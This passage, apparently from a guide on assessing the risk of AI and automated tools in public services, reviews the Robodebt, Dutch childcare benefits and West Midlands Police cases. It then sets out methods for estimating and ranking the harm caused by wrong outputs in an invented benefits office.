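In 2015 the Australian government decided to recover welfare overpayments by comparing the income people had declared to the Department of Human Services (DHS) with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights of the period, and DHS treated the average as the person's income. But the law based entitlement on what someone actually earned in each fortnight, as the Royal Commission points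 out in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

A hypothetical student earns $1,300 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13. Her employer reports $16,900 for the year, which averages $650 a fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above $150, she appears to owe $250 for each fortnight on benefit, or $3,250 in total. DHS could add a 10% penalty, although she had declared every dollar correctly.

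Before Robodebt, a mismatch only prompted a review. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide payment details. Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. DHS therefore removed officers from most cases and left recipients to disprove the debt. Some needed payslips that were five years old, although the DHS website had told people to keep them for six months.

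DHS had good reason to expect that many people would never reply, because only about 40% made contact in its 2015 pilots. Staff still deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters to push people online. Some recipients logged on and confirmed the employer's annual figure because it was correct, without being warned that DHS would average it. An override rate would have been meaningless because most cases had no official who could override the result.

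People inside the government noticed the flaw before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. Policy staff warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how an assistant director in the DHS compliance branch also objected that the proposal was going ahead untested.

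Two ministers received the legal warning in a February 2015 minute, which stated that the plan would need a change in the law. The social services minister signed it on 20 February. By 3 March, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that left out averaging and the legal risk and stated that no legislation was required. Australia's anti-corruption commission, NACC (2026), has since found that one official intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the cabinet submission. It found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people whose cases it examined and none by the other four.

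Many more people noticed the problem once the letters went out. Macdonald reports that public servants felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that some left. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Tribunal members ruled against averaging in many cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but DHS kept using the method on everyone else.

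*Accountability and justice*, a submission calling for a royal commission, reports that the government raised an estimated $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts through Robodebt against about 433,000 people and pursued 381,000 of them for almost $752 million. The New Daily (2023) reports that the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019 and that a $1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020. The government had hoped that the package containing Robodebt would save $1.7 billion over five years. Some people died by suicide after receiving debt notices, their mothers told the Commission, and these deaths were a greater harm than the financial losses.

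Two of the remedies recommended by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would suit any organisation's escalation map. The first is that, within three months, Social Services should either finish a draft legal advice or record why it will not, so that nobody can leave an unwelcome warning in draft. The second is that both departments should have a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention. In the invented benefits office, an appeals officer who reversed three refusals for the same reason would report the pattern to the manager who can suspend the recommender.

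### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and later recovered it from parents who turned out not to qualify. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International found in 2021 that these officials received no explanation of the scores, so they did not know what to look for. The Dutch data protection authority had concluded in 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory.

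The model only chose whom to check, and most of the damage came from what followed. The authority could stop payments while it investigated, and for years it demanded the whole benefit back over small faults, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law, so parents who appealed lost even though the court had the power to reverse the decision.

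In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, an adviser inside the authority, had already written in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her managers did not act on the memo, and the public learned of it only in 2020. In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same group, which included more than 200 families. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. It had already promised each affected parent at least €30,000, and tens of thousands have since qualified.

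It is uncertain how much of this to attribute to the model. The authority stopped payments to the families Palmen and the ombudsman wrote about because it suspected their childminding agency, not because of the parents' individual scores. An investigator who traced only the model's outputs would miss those families, but would still need the outputs to see that the model exposed some parents to the repayment rule more often than others.

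### West Midlands Police

In October 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on sports events, considered whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police preferred to exclude them, largely because of violence around the club's match in Amsterdam a year earlier.

Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, examined the police's evidence in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), which lists eight inaccuracies in a report that the force wrote for the group. One was a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United on 9 November 2023, which never took place. An interviewee from the force told Cooke that it came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". According to the parliamentary Home Affairs Committee's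 *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), confidential evidence indicates that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query.

The dates help establish what the AI output influenced. The group advised excluding the fans on 16 October, and the false match appeared in the report for its meeting on 24 October, so it cannot have caused the original decision. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, wrongly attributes the ban to the false report. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated. Anyone collecting cases from such databases should check them against the original documents.

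The AI may still have contributed. On 9 October the group's chair asked the force for a clearer rationale. The commander's reply the next day contained doubtful claims about Amsterdam, and the Committee understands that some of them came from an AI search. Officers did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October, but Cooke thinks the commanders would have had those errors in mind. The chair then wanted the report of 24 October to support a "wholly fresh consideration" of the ban, which stayed in place. Nobody can now establish whether the outcome would have been different without Copilot. The force also feared protests and had given great weight to a remark by Dutch police that they would never want the club back in Amsterdam.

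Most of the errors on Cooke's list have no proven connection with AI, but they too exaggerated the danger from the fans. The force wrote that 5,000 officers had been on duty in Amsterdam. Its own records of a call with Dutch commanders put the number at about 2,000, and the same commanders told inspectors it was 1,200. The report described Maccabi fans throwing members of the public into a river, while Dutch police described one Maccabi fan in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke attributes the slant to confirmation bias. If officers already expected to find such evidence, a false claim from Copilot would not have seemed odd to them.

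The force had an intelligence structure that should have validated the material, but some of it bypassed that structure, and the officer in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing the report. According to the Committee, the use of Copilot was also unauthorised, and senior officers did not initially know about it. A list of approved tools would therefore not have revealed its use. Tracing each claim in the report back to its source would have exposed the false match within minutes, since a fixture list was enough to disprove it.

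The Home Office also missed a chance to step in. On 8 October its officials asked the national football policing unit about a possible ban, and four minutes later they learned that one was likely. The Committee concluded that the officials failed to escalate this appropriately. Ministers objected publicly after the decision, when it was much harder to change.

Outsiders found the errors. In November The Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about the force's claims, some of which they did not recognise. On 1 December MPs asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the West Ham match, and he denied that the claim had come from an AI search. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the claim came from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January, 80 days after the group's meeting. The Committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, because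 he had not been briefed, but found that people in the force knew about the use of AI by his second appearance.

Cooke published his findings on 14 January, and the home secretary told parliament that she had lost confidence in Guildford (Al-Monitor, 2026). Guildford retired two days later. According to Wood (2026), he was paid £57,800 for loss of office, which the police commissioner's office calls the contractual minimum. In August the IOPC, which investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, notified Guildford, three officers and a staff member that it was investigating their conduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The notices do not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow.

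Some of the recorded harm and expense had little to do with AI. Policing the match cost about £2 million, but the force would have had to police it anyway. Much of the damage to relations with local Jewish residents came from the ban itself and from the force's failure to consult them. *West Midlands Police scandal must not be repeated, warn Jewish leaders* (Prinsley, 2026) reports that trust had not fully recovered by August, when Jewish leaders were still warning against a repeat. Everyday service seems to have held up. HMICFRS's *West Midlands Police makes improvements in the service provided to the public* rated the force good in one area and adequate in seven, and found that it had maintained its performance despite the change of leaders.

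### Mistakes that somebody caught

A child protection report that a worker in Victoria drafted with ChatGPT's help could also have ended badly, but a legal officer who had reason to question it caught the error in time. This was probably partly luck, since the department knew little about how its staff used such tools.

The manual reviews that Robodebt replaced were a more dependable check. They also began with a mismatch between two income figures, which can easily look like an overpayment when there is none. But the officer had time to open the file and the legal power to demand better evidence from the employer, and did both before the department raised a debt. This check did not depend on one person being unusually alert. However, it could handle only 20,000 files a year, and the government removed it to save money. A workflow map should record which errors a step like this catches, so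 that anyone who proposes removing it has to say what will catch them instead.

### Which harms came first

The table gives the approximate order of events in the three cases.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | West Midlands Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody with standing questions the case | Late 2014 | March 2017 | 9 October 2025 |
| People outside suffer the decision | From 2015 | By 2014 | 16 October 2025 |
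| Heavy public criticism | End of 2016 | 2018 | Autumn 2025 |
| A court or the organisation corrects the error | November 2019 | October 2019 | 12 January 2026 |
| Consequences for leaders or officials | Corruption findings, March 2026 | Government resigns, January 2021 | Chief constable retires, January 2026 |

In each case, people outside the organisation were harmed first, through wrong debts, stopped payments or a ban. For a while the organisation seemed to lose nothing. Robodebt was bringing in money, so a finance report from 2017 could have shown the scheme as a success. The organisation then lost trust once claimants, journalists or foreign police had compared the official version with their own evidence. Legal liability and repayments followed in the two benefits cases. Leaders and officials faced consequences late, in the Robodebt case more than a decade after the first legal warning.

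All three organisations added to the harm by defending their original error after a warning. Australian officials concealed the legal problem, and Robodebt continued for almost three years after the criticism became heavy. The Dutch authority did not use its adviser's memo, and the West Midlands force twice gave parliament a wrong account of where its false claim had come from. When an office traces its own incidents, it should therefore record the dates of the first warning and the correction, and count the decisions it made in between.

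A failure can do harm through its scale or its prominence. Robodebt applied one faulty formula to hundreds of thousands of people, so its errors were correlated and nearly all went against the recipient. West Midlands Police made a single recommendation about a football match, which ended a chief constable's career because the decision was very public and the evidence for it was easy to check. A workflow with few cases can therefore still be consequential, which matters when the office quantifies harm.

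These records rarely mention lost skill, although it was prominent in the Arkansas home-care case. Inquiries mostly look for misconduct and unlawful decisions. They rarely test whether staff could still do the work by hand, so the lack of such findings is weak evidence that no skill was lost.

### Why past failures say little about frequency

Cases like these are public because they went badly. They show how harm spreads and which links can fail, but not how often a wrong output leads to harm. Suppose a large organisation receives 200 internal warnings a year and ignores 100, and one of the ignored warnings leads to a scandal. The inquiry will find that warning but not the 99 others that came to nothing, so a reader could easily conclude that ignoring a warning usually ends in disaster.

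Some failures never reach an inquiry because the people affected don't know that anything went wrong, as when a chatbot wrongly tells someone not to apply. Missing records also limit what an inquiry can find. The West Midlands officer who spoke to the Dutch police threw away his handwritten notes, so Cooke could not establish exactly what they had told him.

An organisation can correct for some of this by tracing its own ordinary errors. The invented office could take the 8 files in which senior staff found that a caseworker had accepted a wrong proposal, follow each from the recommender's summary to the present day, and ask the same questions as in the public cases. Perhaps two applicants appealed and won, one reapplied, one received money she was not entitled to, and four did nothing. At an hour a file, this takes one working day. The office should also speak to the four who did nothing,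 since no complaint or appeal will bring their cases back to it.

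## Estimating the harm if the output is wrong

Tracing one file from a wrong output to the present day tells an organisation what a mistake did to one person. To compare workflows, it also needs to know how many mistakes last and how much damage they do in a year. It can work this out as a chain of factors:

lasting errors a year = cases × share of outputs that are wrong × share of those that staff follow × share of those that later checks miss × share of those that appeals leave in place

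harm a year = lasting errors × cost of one lasting error

A lasting error is one that nobody corrects. For the recommender in the invented benefits office, the first formula gives 120,000 × 4% × 60% × 90% × 85%, or about 2,200 lasting errors a year. At £1,800 each, they cause about £4.0 million of harm a year.

### Where each figure comes from

| Factor | Invented office | Source | Main weakness |
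|---|---|---|---|
| Applications a year | 120,000 | Case system | Little, in a normal year |
| Recommendations that are seriously wrong | 4% | 16 of the audit's 400 files | Few files, and the answer key may contain mistakes |
| Wrong recommendations that caseworkers follow | 60% | The same audit | Staff take more care when tested |
| Errors that the payments team misses | 90% | A sample of decisions the team has passed | The team records what it catches, not what it misses |
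| Errors that appeals leave in place | 85% | Appeal records and calls to refused applicants | Nobody appeals against a wrong approval |
| Cost of a lasting error | £1,800 | Payment records and interviews | Many losses never reach the office's records |

The audit's interval for the 60% figure is 43 to 75%. If the other figures stay the same, the number of lasting errors is between about 1,600 and 2,750.

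The share of errors a step catches applies only to the errors that got past the previous step. Suppose a payments team reviews decisions before the letters go out, and catches 40% of the errors in a training exercise. It may catch only 10% in real work, because caseworkers have already removed the obvious ones. An office that used the 40% would assume 60% of the remaining errors get through instead of 90%, and would underestimate the harm by a third.

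*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) builds a similar chain for food assistance in the United States, using a simulation to compare ways of checking cases before the state pays. It assumes that an AI tool would flag 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that reviewers would correct 80% of the errors they were shown. Together these steps would remove at most 64% of visible errors, and none of the errors that leave no trace in the file, such as wages from a job the applicant never mentioned. For comparison, one state projected from its own records that quick checks of selected cases would cut its overall payment error rate by about 25%.

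The appeals figure also combines two very different groups. In the invented office, three-quarters of the errors are wrong refusals, and appeals correct a fifth of those. Appeals correct none of the wrong approvals, so they correct 15% of errors overall.

The cost of an error is usually the least reliable figure. The invented office assumes that a wrongly refused applicant loses £250 a month for eight months, until she applies again, and that a wrong approval costs the office £1,300 before someone stops it. About 70% of the lasting errors are refusals, so the average cost is roughly £1,800 per error. That average leaves out the loan she took out in the meantime and the day she spent on the phone.

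Using the cost of errors in one benefit to estimate the cost in another is risky. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) has examined two systems that read scanned documents and apply fixed rules to them. VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025) estimates that faulty decisions on burial benefits underpaid about 2,000 claimants by $1.9 million, or around $950 each. Its *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) reports that at least 2% of about 8,100 decisions led to improper payments of at least $2.7 million. That is very roughly $17,000 each, since both figures are minimums. The burial benefit is paid once, while the death benefit is paid every month.

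The cost of errors can also jump at a threshold, which a fixed price per error does not capture. From October 2027, an American state whose food-assistance payment error rate reaches 6% must pay part of the benefit bill itself, starting at 5% of the total. For a state just below 6%, a few more errors could cost more than all the previous ones together.

### What counts as an error

The audit found the recommender wrong on 10% of files, but the harm estimate uses 4% because it counts only errors above a set size. The audit counted every departure from the senior caseworkers' answer, including wrong decisions about awards of a pound or two a week. Similarly, American auditors who re-examined food-assistance cases in 2024 counted a payment as wrong only if it was out by more than $56.

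How an organisation defines a wrong output can matter more than any improvement in measurement. VA OIG's review of death benefits found at least one legal or procedural deficiency in nearly all of the 8,100 decisions or the letters that announced them. In most cases, the evidence still supported granting the benefit. The system's error rate was therefore either nearly 100% or a few percent, depending on whether an error means any deficiency or only a grant the evidence didn't support.

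Measured accuracy also depends on the unit counted. *The Monday Morning Workload Report* (2021) explains that the Veterans Benefits Administration, which handles claims for the Department of Veterans Affairs, measures accuracy both per medical issue and per claim. A processor who decides 15 of a veteran's 16 issues correctly scores 93.7% per issue, but the whole claim counts as wrong. FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* gives the department's accuracy as 94% per issue and 83% per claim. The article cites these figures while discussing AI and speed, but does not say that AI caused the errors.

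Those two rates describe the same work. If every claim had three issues and errors on them were independent, 94% per issue would give 0.94³, or 83% per claim.

The error rate and the number of cases must use the same unit, but suppliers tend to quote error rates for a smaller unit, such as a single fact rather than a whole recommendation. In the invented office, each recommendation depends on six facts, such as income and rent. If the recommender gets each fact right 99.3% of the time, and one wrong fact spoils the recommendation, it will be wrong on about 4% of applications. A manager who applied the supplier's 0.7% error rate to 120,000 applications would expect about 390 lasting errors instead of 2,200.

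### Compared with work without AI

Some of the £4.0 million would have been lost even without the recommender, because caseworkers also make mistakes. The estimate also omits the correct recommendations that caseworkers reject, which were 1.1% in the audit. These add about 1,300 wrong decisions a year, of which roughly 1,000 remain uncorrected, assuming that all are serious.

| Invented office | Serious wrong decisions | Lasting errors a year |
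|---|---|---|
| With the recommender: wrong recommendations followed | 2,880 | 2,200 |
| With the recommender: right recommendations rejected | 1,280 | 980 |
| With the recommender: total | 4,160 (3.5%) | 3,200 |
| Caseworkers alone, if they err in 5% of cases | 6,000 (5%) | 4,600 |

On these figures, switching off the recommender would add about 1,400 lasting errors a year. The workflow is still consequential, and may deserve the closest supervision in the organisation, because the recommender influences decisions that deprive people of their income when they are wrong.

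The advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. The unaided error rate of 5% is 20 errors in 400 files, and its 95% interval, about 3 to 8%, includes the assisted rate of 3.5%. If the office also counts small errors, the audit's rates are 7% with the recommender and 7.5% without it, a gap of only half a percentage point. The comparison also assumes that the payments team and the appeals officers catch both kinds of mistake equally often. They may find an unaided caseworker's slip easier to spot than a well-written but wrong summary.

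Public arguments about AI and accuracy often lack this kind of comparison. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that a senior benefits official at the Department of Veterans Affairs credited AI-assisted tools with an accuracy of 93.95% per issue, the best 12-month figure in two years. The War Horse, a military news site, points out that accuracy has been below the department's 98% target for more than a decade. Gallucci, in *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*, a statement to Congress for the Veterans of Foreign Wars, argues that quality has not kept up with faster processing and that mistakes lead to reviews and appeals.

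None of them can show how accurate the same staff would have been on the same claims without the tools. Cohen (2026), a member of Congress, asked the department how many claims processed with AI had errors and at what stage staff found them. Those figures would be a start, although staff may not find every error. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Thomas (2026) warned on behalf of GAO's auditors that generative AI's opacity could limit the department's ability to detect errors.

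### When errors come together

Using the yearly average also means assuming that each week is much like the next. If the 2,200 lasting errors were independent, chance alone would typically move the yearly total by only about 47 (the square root of 2,200) either way. A board could watch that total for years and conclude that the risk was small and stable.

Suppose the government then changes a rule for one type of claim, which makes up a quarter of applications, and nobody updates the recommender. For eight weeks, 30% of its recommendations on those claims are wrong. The office handles about 4,600 such claims in that time, and 4,600 × 30% × 60% × 90% × 85% gives about 640 lasting errors, compared with the usual 85 or so. The yearly total rises by only a quarter, but the extra errors all fall on people making this type of claim, whose chance of a lasting error during those weeks goes from about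 2% to 14%.

These errors are correlated because they share a cause, affect many cases and go in the same direction. The estimate of 640 lasting errors is probably too low. It assumes caseworkers follow 60% of wrong recommendations, a figure from an audit in which some of them recognised the wrong answers. After a rule change, they may not know the new rule either. If they followed every wrong recommendation, there would be about 1,060 lasting errors. But caseworkers who don't know the rule would make the same mistake without AI, so the office cannot attribute all of these errors to the recommender.

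The delay before someone fixes the fault matters most, and a change to US burial benefits shows how long it can be. A law passed in January 2021 widened eligibility to claim the cost of transporting a veteran's body, with effect from 5 January 2023. The benefits service began requesting a software change in August 2022 but did not understand the law's full scope until the department's lawyers pointed it out in March 2023. Programmers installed the fix in August 2023. Staff then reviewed about 5,600 claims and settled the last one in February 2024.

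If the invented office also took about 30 weeks, the rule change would leave about 2,400 lasting errors, more than the recommender normally leaves in a year across all types of claim.

The service had checked samples of automated claims every month since October 2022, but VA OIG reports that the March 2023 check was the first to show the fault, after the lawyers' warning. The checkers in January and February had probably been applying the same misreading of the rule that was built into the software. Once they knew the rule, they found nine claims with errors in a sample of only 45, though the record does not show how many of the nine came from this fault.

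An office can shorten the delay by splitting its samples by claim type. Suppose senior staff in the invented office check 100 finished decisions a month and normally find three or four serious errors. During the rule change they would find about seven, which a manager might dismiss because that many would turn up by chance in about one month in 15. But about five of the seven would be among the 25 decisions on the affected claim type, where she would normally expect one at most. Chance would produce five there in only about one month in 500.

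In the burial case, auditors estimated that the software had wrongly denied transport costs in about 4,000 claims, all of which staff had corrected before the auditors arrived. In another 1,300 claims, the survivors never received the money. An office that can list everyone a fault has affected can greatly reduce the second-to-last factor in the harm formula, but only after people have waited for months.

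An average can hide worse results for one group, even when nothing has changed. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4 million job applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. American regulators look closely at a selection method if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, and these rates pass the test easily. When the researchers examined each position separately, as the regulators' guidelines require, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. A benefits office should likewise calculate its error rates by type of claim and, where the law lets it hold the data, by group.

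### Different models, similar mistakes

A second AI model used to check the first will miss more errors if the two tend to fail on the same cases. If the recommender and the checking model were each wrong on 4% of applications and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.16%, or about 190 applications a year. If the checker failed on half of the recommender's errors, both would be wrong on 2,400 a year.

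The evidence suggests that different models' errors overlap a good deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had been guessing. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. A benefits office that uses one model to check another may therefore have a less independent check after replacing both with more accurate ones.

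Newer models have the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 difficult maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. Pairwise similarity between the models predicted only about 2.3%, so testing them in pairs would have understated the danger. No method that picks one of the models' answers, such as a majority vote, can get those 17 problems right. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems (the 95% interval is 3 to 8%), and maths problems are very different from benefit claims.

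*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from three companies correlated at 0.77 on average across 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. A second human opinion is therefore more useful than a second model's if the person and the model are about equally accurate.

An office can test this by running the checking model on the files the recommender got wrong in the audit and counting how many it also gets wrong. It should not use another model to write the answer key, because the 4% in the harm formula would then come out too low. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

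Shared suppliers extend the problem beyond one organisation. Some employers in the pymetrics data used exactly the same model, so an applicant rejected by one was certain to be rejected by the other. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms rejected 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. In a simulation where everyone applied for every position, each person got a recommendation from at least one model. Job applicants can sometimes escape a bad score by applying widely, but a person who needs housing support usually has only one office to apply to. If the appeals body buys its summaries from the same supplier, an appeal may repeat the office's mistake.

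Researchers disagree about how bad such sharing is. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that decisions can get worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each user alone and no unexpected shock occurs. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are more sceptical of the harm and warn against condemning shared algorithms by a quick analogy with farms that grow a single crop. Others argue that in hiring, a similar number of people find work whichever algorithm employers use, because employers have the same jobs to fill. That argument is weaker for benefits, because an office has no fixed number of awards to give out, so when it wrongly refuses one person, nobody else receives her money.

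### Harm without a price

A cost per error leaves out some losses. The law required the letters about American death benefits to list any findings in the claimant's favour, because these normally bind later decision-makers, but some of the automated letters left them out. A widow could have received the right amount and still not known about a finding that would help her in a later claim. In the burial cases, about 4,700 claims ended without any decision on transport costs, so those people had no refusal to challenge. Some of them may have had no costs to reclaim, so an estimate in money would show no harm to them, even though the department had not given them the decision the law entitled them to.

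Lost trust is hard to measure in money because the people who lose it often disappear from the records. Someone who hears that a neighbour was wrongly refused may never apply. The invented office could ask local advice centres how many clients chose not to apply and why, which would give it a number of people affected, though not a cost in pounds.

Lost skill harms an organisation only when it needs that skill. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that losing a narrow skill to a reliable tool, as many people have lost speed at mental arithmetic, is a smaller worry. Language models are not yet as reliable as a calculator, and they can weaken several connected abilities at once, including the judgement people need to check the model. Putting a monetary value on a three-point fall in caseworkers' unaided accuracy would be misleading, because the loss depends on whether the tool fails and for how long.

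The estimate should describe these harms in plain words next to the money figure, stating who loses which right, how many people lose it, and whether anyone could restore it later. Giving them a token value, such as £100 for each missing explanation, would make them look negligible beside a wrong payment.

### Scales, scenarios and money

Organisations usually estimate harm in one of three ways, and each suits a different situation.

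| Method | What people do | Where it helps | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity scale | Rate an error from 1 to 5 against written examples | Sorting dozens of workflows in a day | People do arithmetic with the ratings |
| Expert scenarios | Estimate separately what would follow from one described failure | Rare failures that have left no records | The experts share a blind spot |
| Money estimate | Multiply the number of lasting errors by their cost | Comparing harm with the price of a safeguard | Losses without a receipt count as zero |

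A severity scale works only if its levels describe events. In the invented office, level 2 could be "an applicant has to send a document twice", level 3 "a family waits six weeks for money it needs" and level 4 "a family loses its home". Raters interpret words like "moderate" and "major" differently, but they can argue about which of these events an error would cause. The numbers only put the levels in order, so multiplying them by a likelihood rating, as many organisations do, can mislead. An error of severity 2 and likelihood 4 scores 8, the same as one of severity 4 and likelihood 2, although losing a home is far more than twice as bad as having to send a document again.

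Scenarios suit events like the rule change because an office may have no record of a similar one. The office could ask a caseworker, an appeals officer, an IT manager, a finance officer and a local welfare adviser to write down, without conferring, how long the fault would last and how many people would lose money. Each gives a low, a likely and a high figure, then they compare answers and may revise them. If the IT manager expects a fix within two weeks and the appeals officer expects six months, finding out what each of them knows is more useful than averaging their estimates. The burial case lasted seven months, which would be a good reason to ask the IT manager again.

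The usual objection to money estimates is that they give false precision. A figure of £4.0 million looks like a measurement, but it depends on 16 wrong files and a guess about how long people go without money. Multiplying uncertain figures also compounds the uncertainty. Suppose the share of wrong recommendations could be out by a factor of 1.65 in either direction, the share that staff follow by 1.3 and the cost per error by 2. If these mistakes are independent, the combined factor is

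exp(√((ln 1.65)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 2)²)) ≈ 2.4

The harm could then range from under £2 million to nearly £10 million a year, even before the office allows for uncertainty about later checks and appeals.

The objection is a better reason to publish the range and round heavily than to give up the estimate. A manager who rates the recommender "high" has already guessed how often it is wrong and how much harm a mistake does, but nobody else can see or correct those guesses. Even a wide range can be enough to make a choice. Chohlas-Wood found that checking cases by statistical risk scores alone would cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags. The ratio depends on assumptions, but the combination remained cheaper across a wide range of them.

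The calculation also shows which figure to improve. In the invented office, uncertainty about the cost per error contributes about 60% of the total under the square root. Auditing another 2,000 files would take about 2,000 hours and reduce the combined uncertainty factor from 2.4 to about 2.1. Interviewing fifty wrongly refused applicants might take 100 hours, and if that narrowed the uncertainty about cost from a factor of 2 to 1.4, the combined factor would fall to about 1.9.

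A more serious problem is that a single total hides who bears the losses. About £3.1 million of the £4.0 million falls on applicants whom the office wrongly refused, and about £0.8 million falls on the office through wrong approvals. If a better checking process cost £1 million a year, an office that considered only its own losses would reject it. Any report to the director should therefore show the two sums separately.

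## Ranking workflows, acting on the ranking and keeping the map current

The invented benefits office now has findings on influence, reliance, escalation and harm for most of its tools. It can rank the tools from these findings, but the order depends heavily on how it combines the four factors.

### Three ways to rank the five tools

Suppose a risk officer rates each finding from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The fraud scorer gets a 5 for reliance because investigators work only on the applications it flags. The office can then rank the tools by the product of their four ratings, by their worst rating (using the next worst to break ties), or by estimated yearly harm. The rank under each method is in brackets.

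| Tool in the invented office | Influence | Reliance | Escalation | Harm of one error | Product | Worst ratings | Harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 144 (3rd) | 4, 4 (4th) | £4.0 million (1st) |
| Fraud scorer | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 400 (1st) | 5, 5 (1st) | £2.0 million (2nd) |
| Public chatbot | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 240 (2nd) | 5, 4 (3rd) | £0.6 million (3rd) |
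| Letter drafter | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 96 (4th) | 4, 4 (5th) | £0.2 million (4th) |
| Meeting-note taker | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 75 (5th) | 5, 5 (2nd) | £0.01 million (5th) |

The fraud scorer's £2.0 million comes from missed frauds and from honest applicants who are refused. The scorer misses about 930 frauds a year, which cost perhaps £1,300 each. Investigators also examine 1,750 honest applicants, and if 28% of them miss the deadline for documents, as in the letter experiment, the office refuses 490. Appeals correct a fifth of those refusals, so about 390 people lose £2,000 each. The letter drafter's lower reply rate accounts for 84 of these people, so they count under both tools.

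Multiplying is quick, and a low rating for influence should pull the total down, because an output that changes no decisions can't do harm through a decision, however much people trust it. But the product depends on arbitrary numbers. If the office had numbered the same five levels 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, the meeting-note taker would jump from last place to third, above the recommender, without any change in the work. The product also leaves out volume, although the recommender feeds into 120,000 applications a year and the notes into about 120 files.

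Sorting by the worst rating gives the same order however the office numbers the levels, and a manager cannot offset one bad rating with three good ones. It would also put a workflow like the West Midlands police report near the top, because a single document did serious damage. The method separates workflows poorly, though, because most rate badly on something. The meeting-note taker comes second here because colleagues who missed the meeting cannot check the notes, although the notes hardly ever decide anything. In an organisation with a hundred workflows, forty might share the top rating.

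Estimated harm is the only one of the three measures that includes volume, and the only one a director can compare with the price of a safeguard. It takes far more work than the other two, and it leaves out losses that have no price. It shows where errors do the most damage, but not which tools to switch off. The recommender ranks first, yet without it caseworkers would probably leave about 1,400 more lasting errors a year.

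For most organisations it makes sense to rate every workflow quickly, estimate harm for those where one error could be serious, and rank those by harm. A manager should then be able to move a workflow up because an error would take away a right or could not be undone, as long as they record the reason in writing, but should need new evidence to move one down.

The ranking needs a separate rule for missing evidence. Nobody has tested, for example, whether the chatbot changes what people do. If 30,000 people a year ask it whether they qualify, and between 0.5% and 5% of them wrongly give up, the harm is between £0.3 million and £3.0 million. The £0.6 million in the table assumes 1%. The upper figure would put the chatbot above the best estimate for the fraud scorer, so the office should measure the chatbot's effect before arguing about its rank. If the office instead gave the chatbot the lowest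 rating for influence because its influence is untested, its product would fall from 240 to 80 and it would drop to fourth place.

### What a high tier triggers in existing schemes

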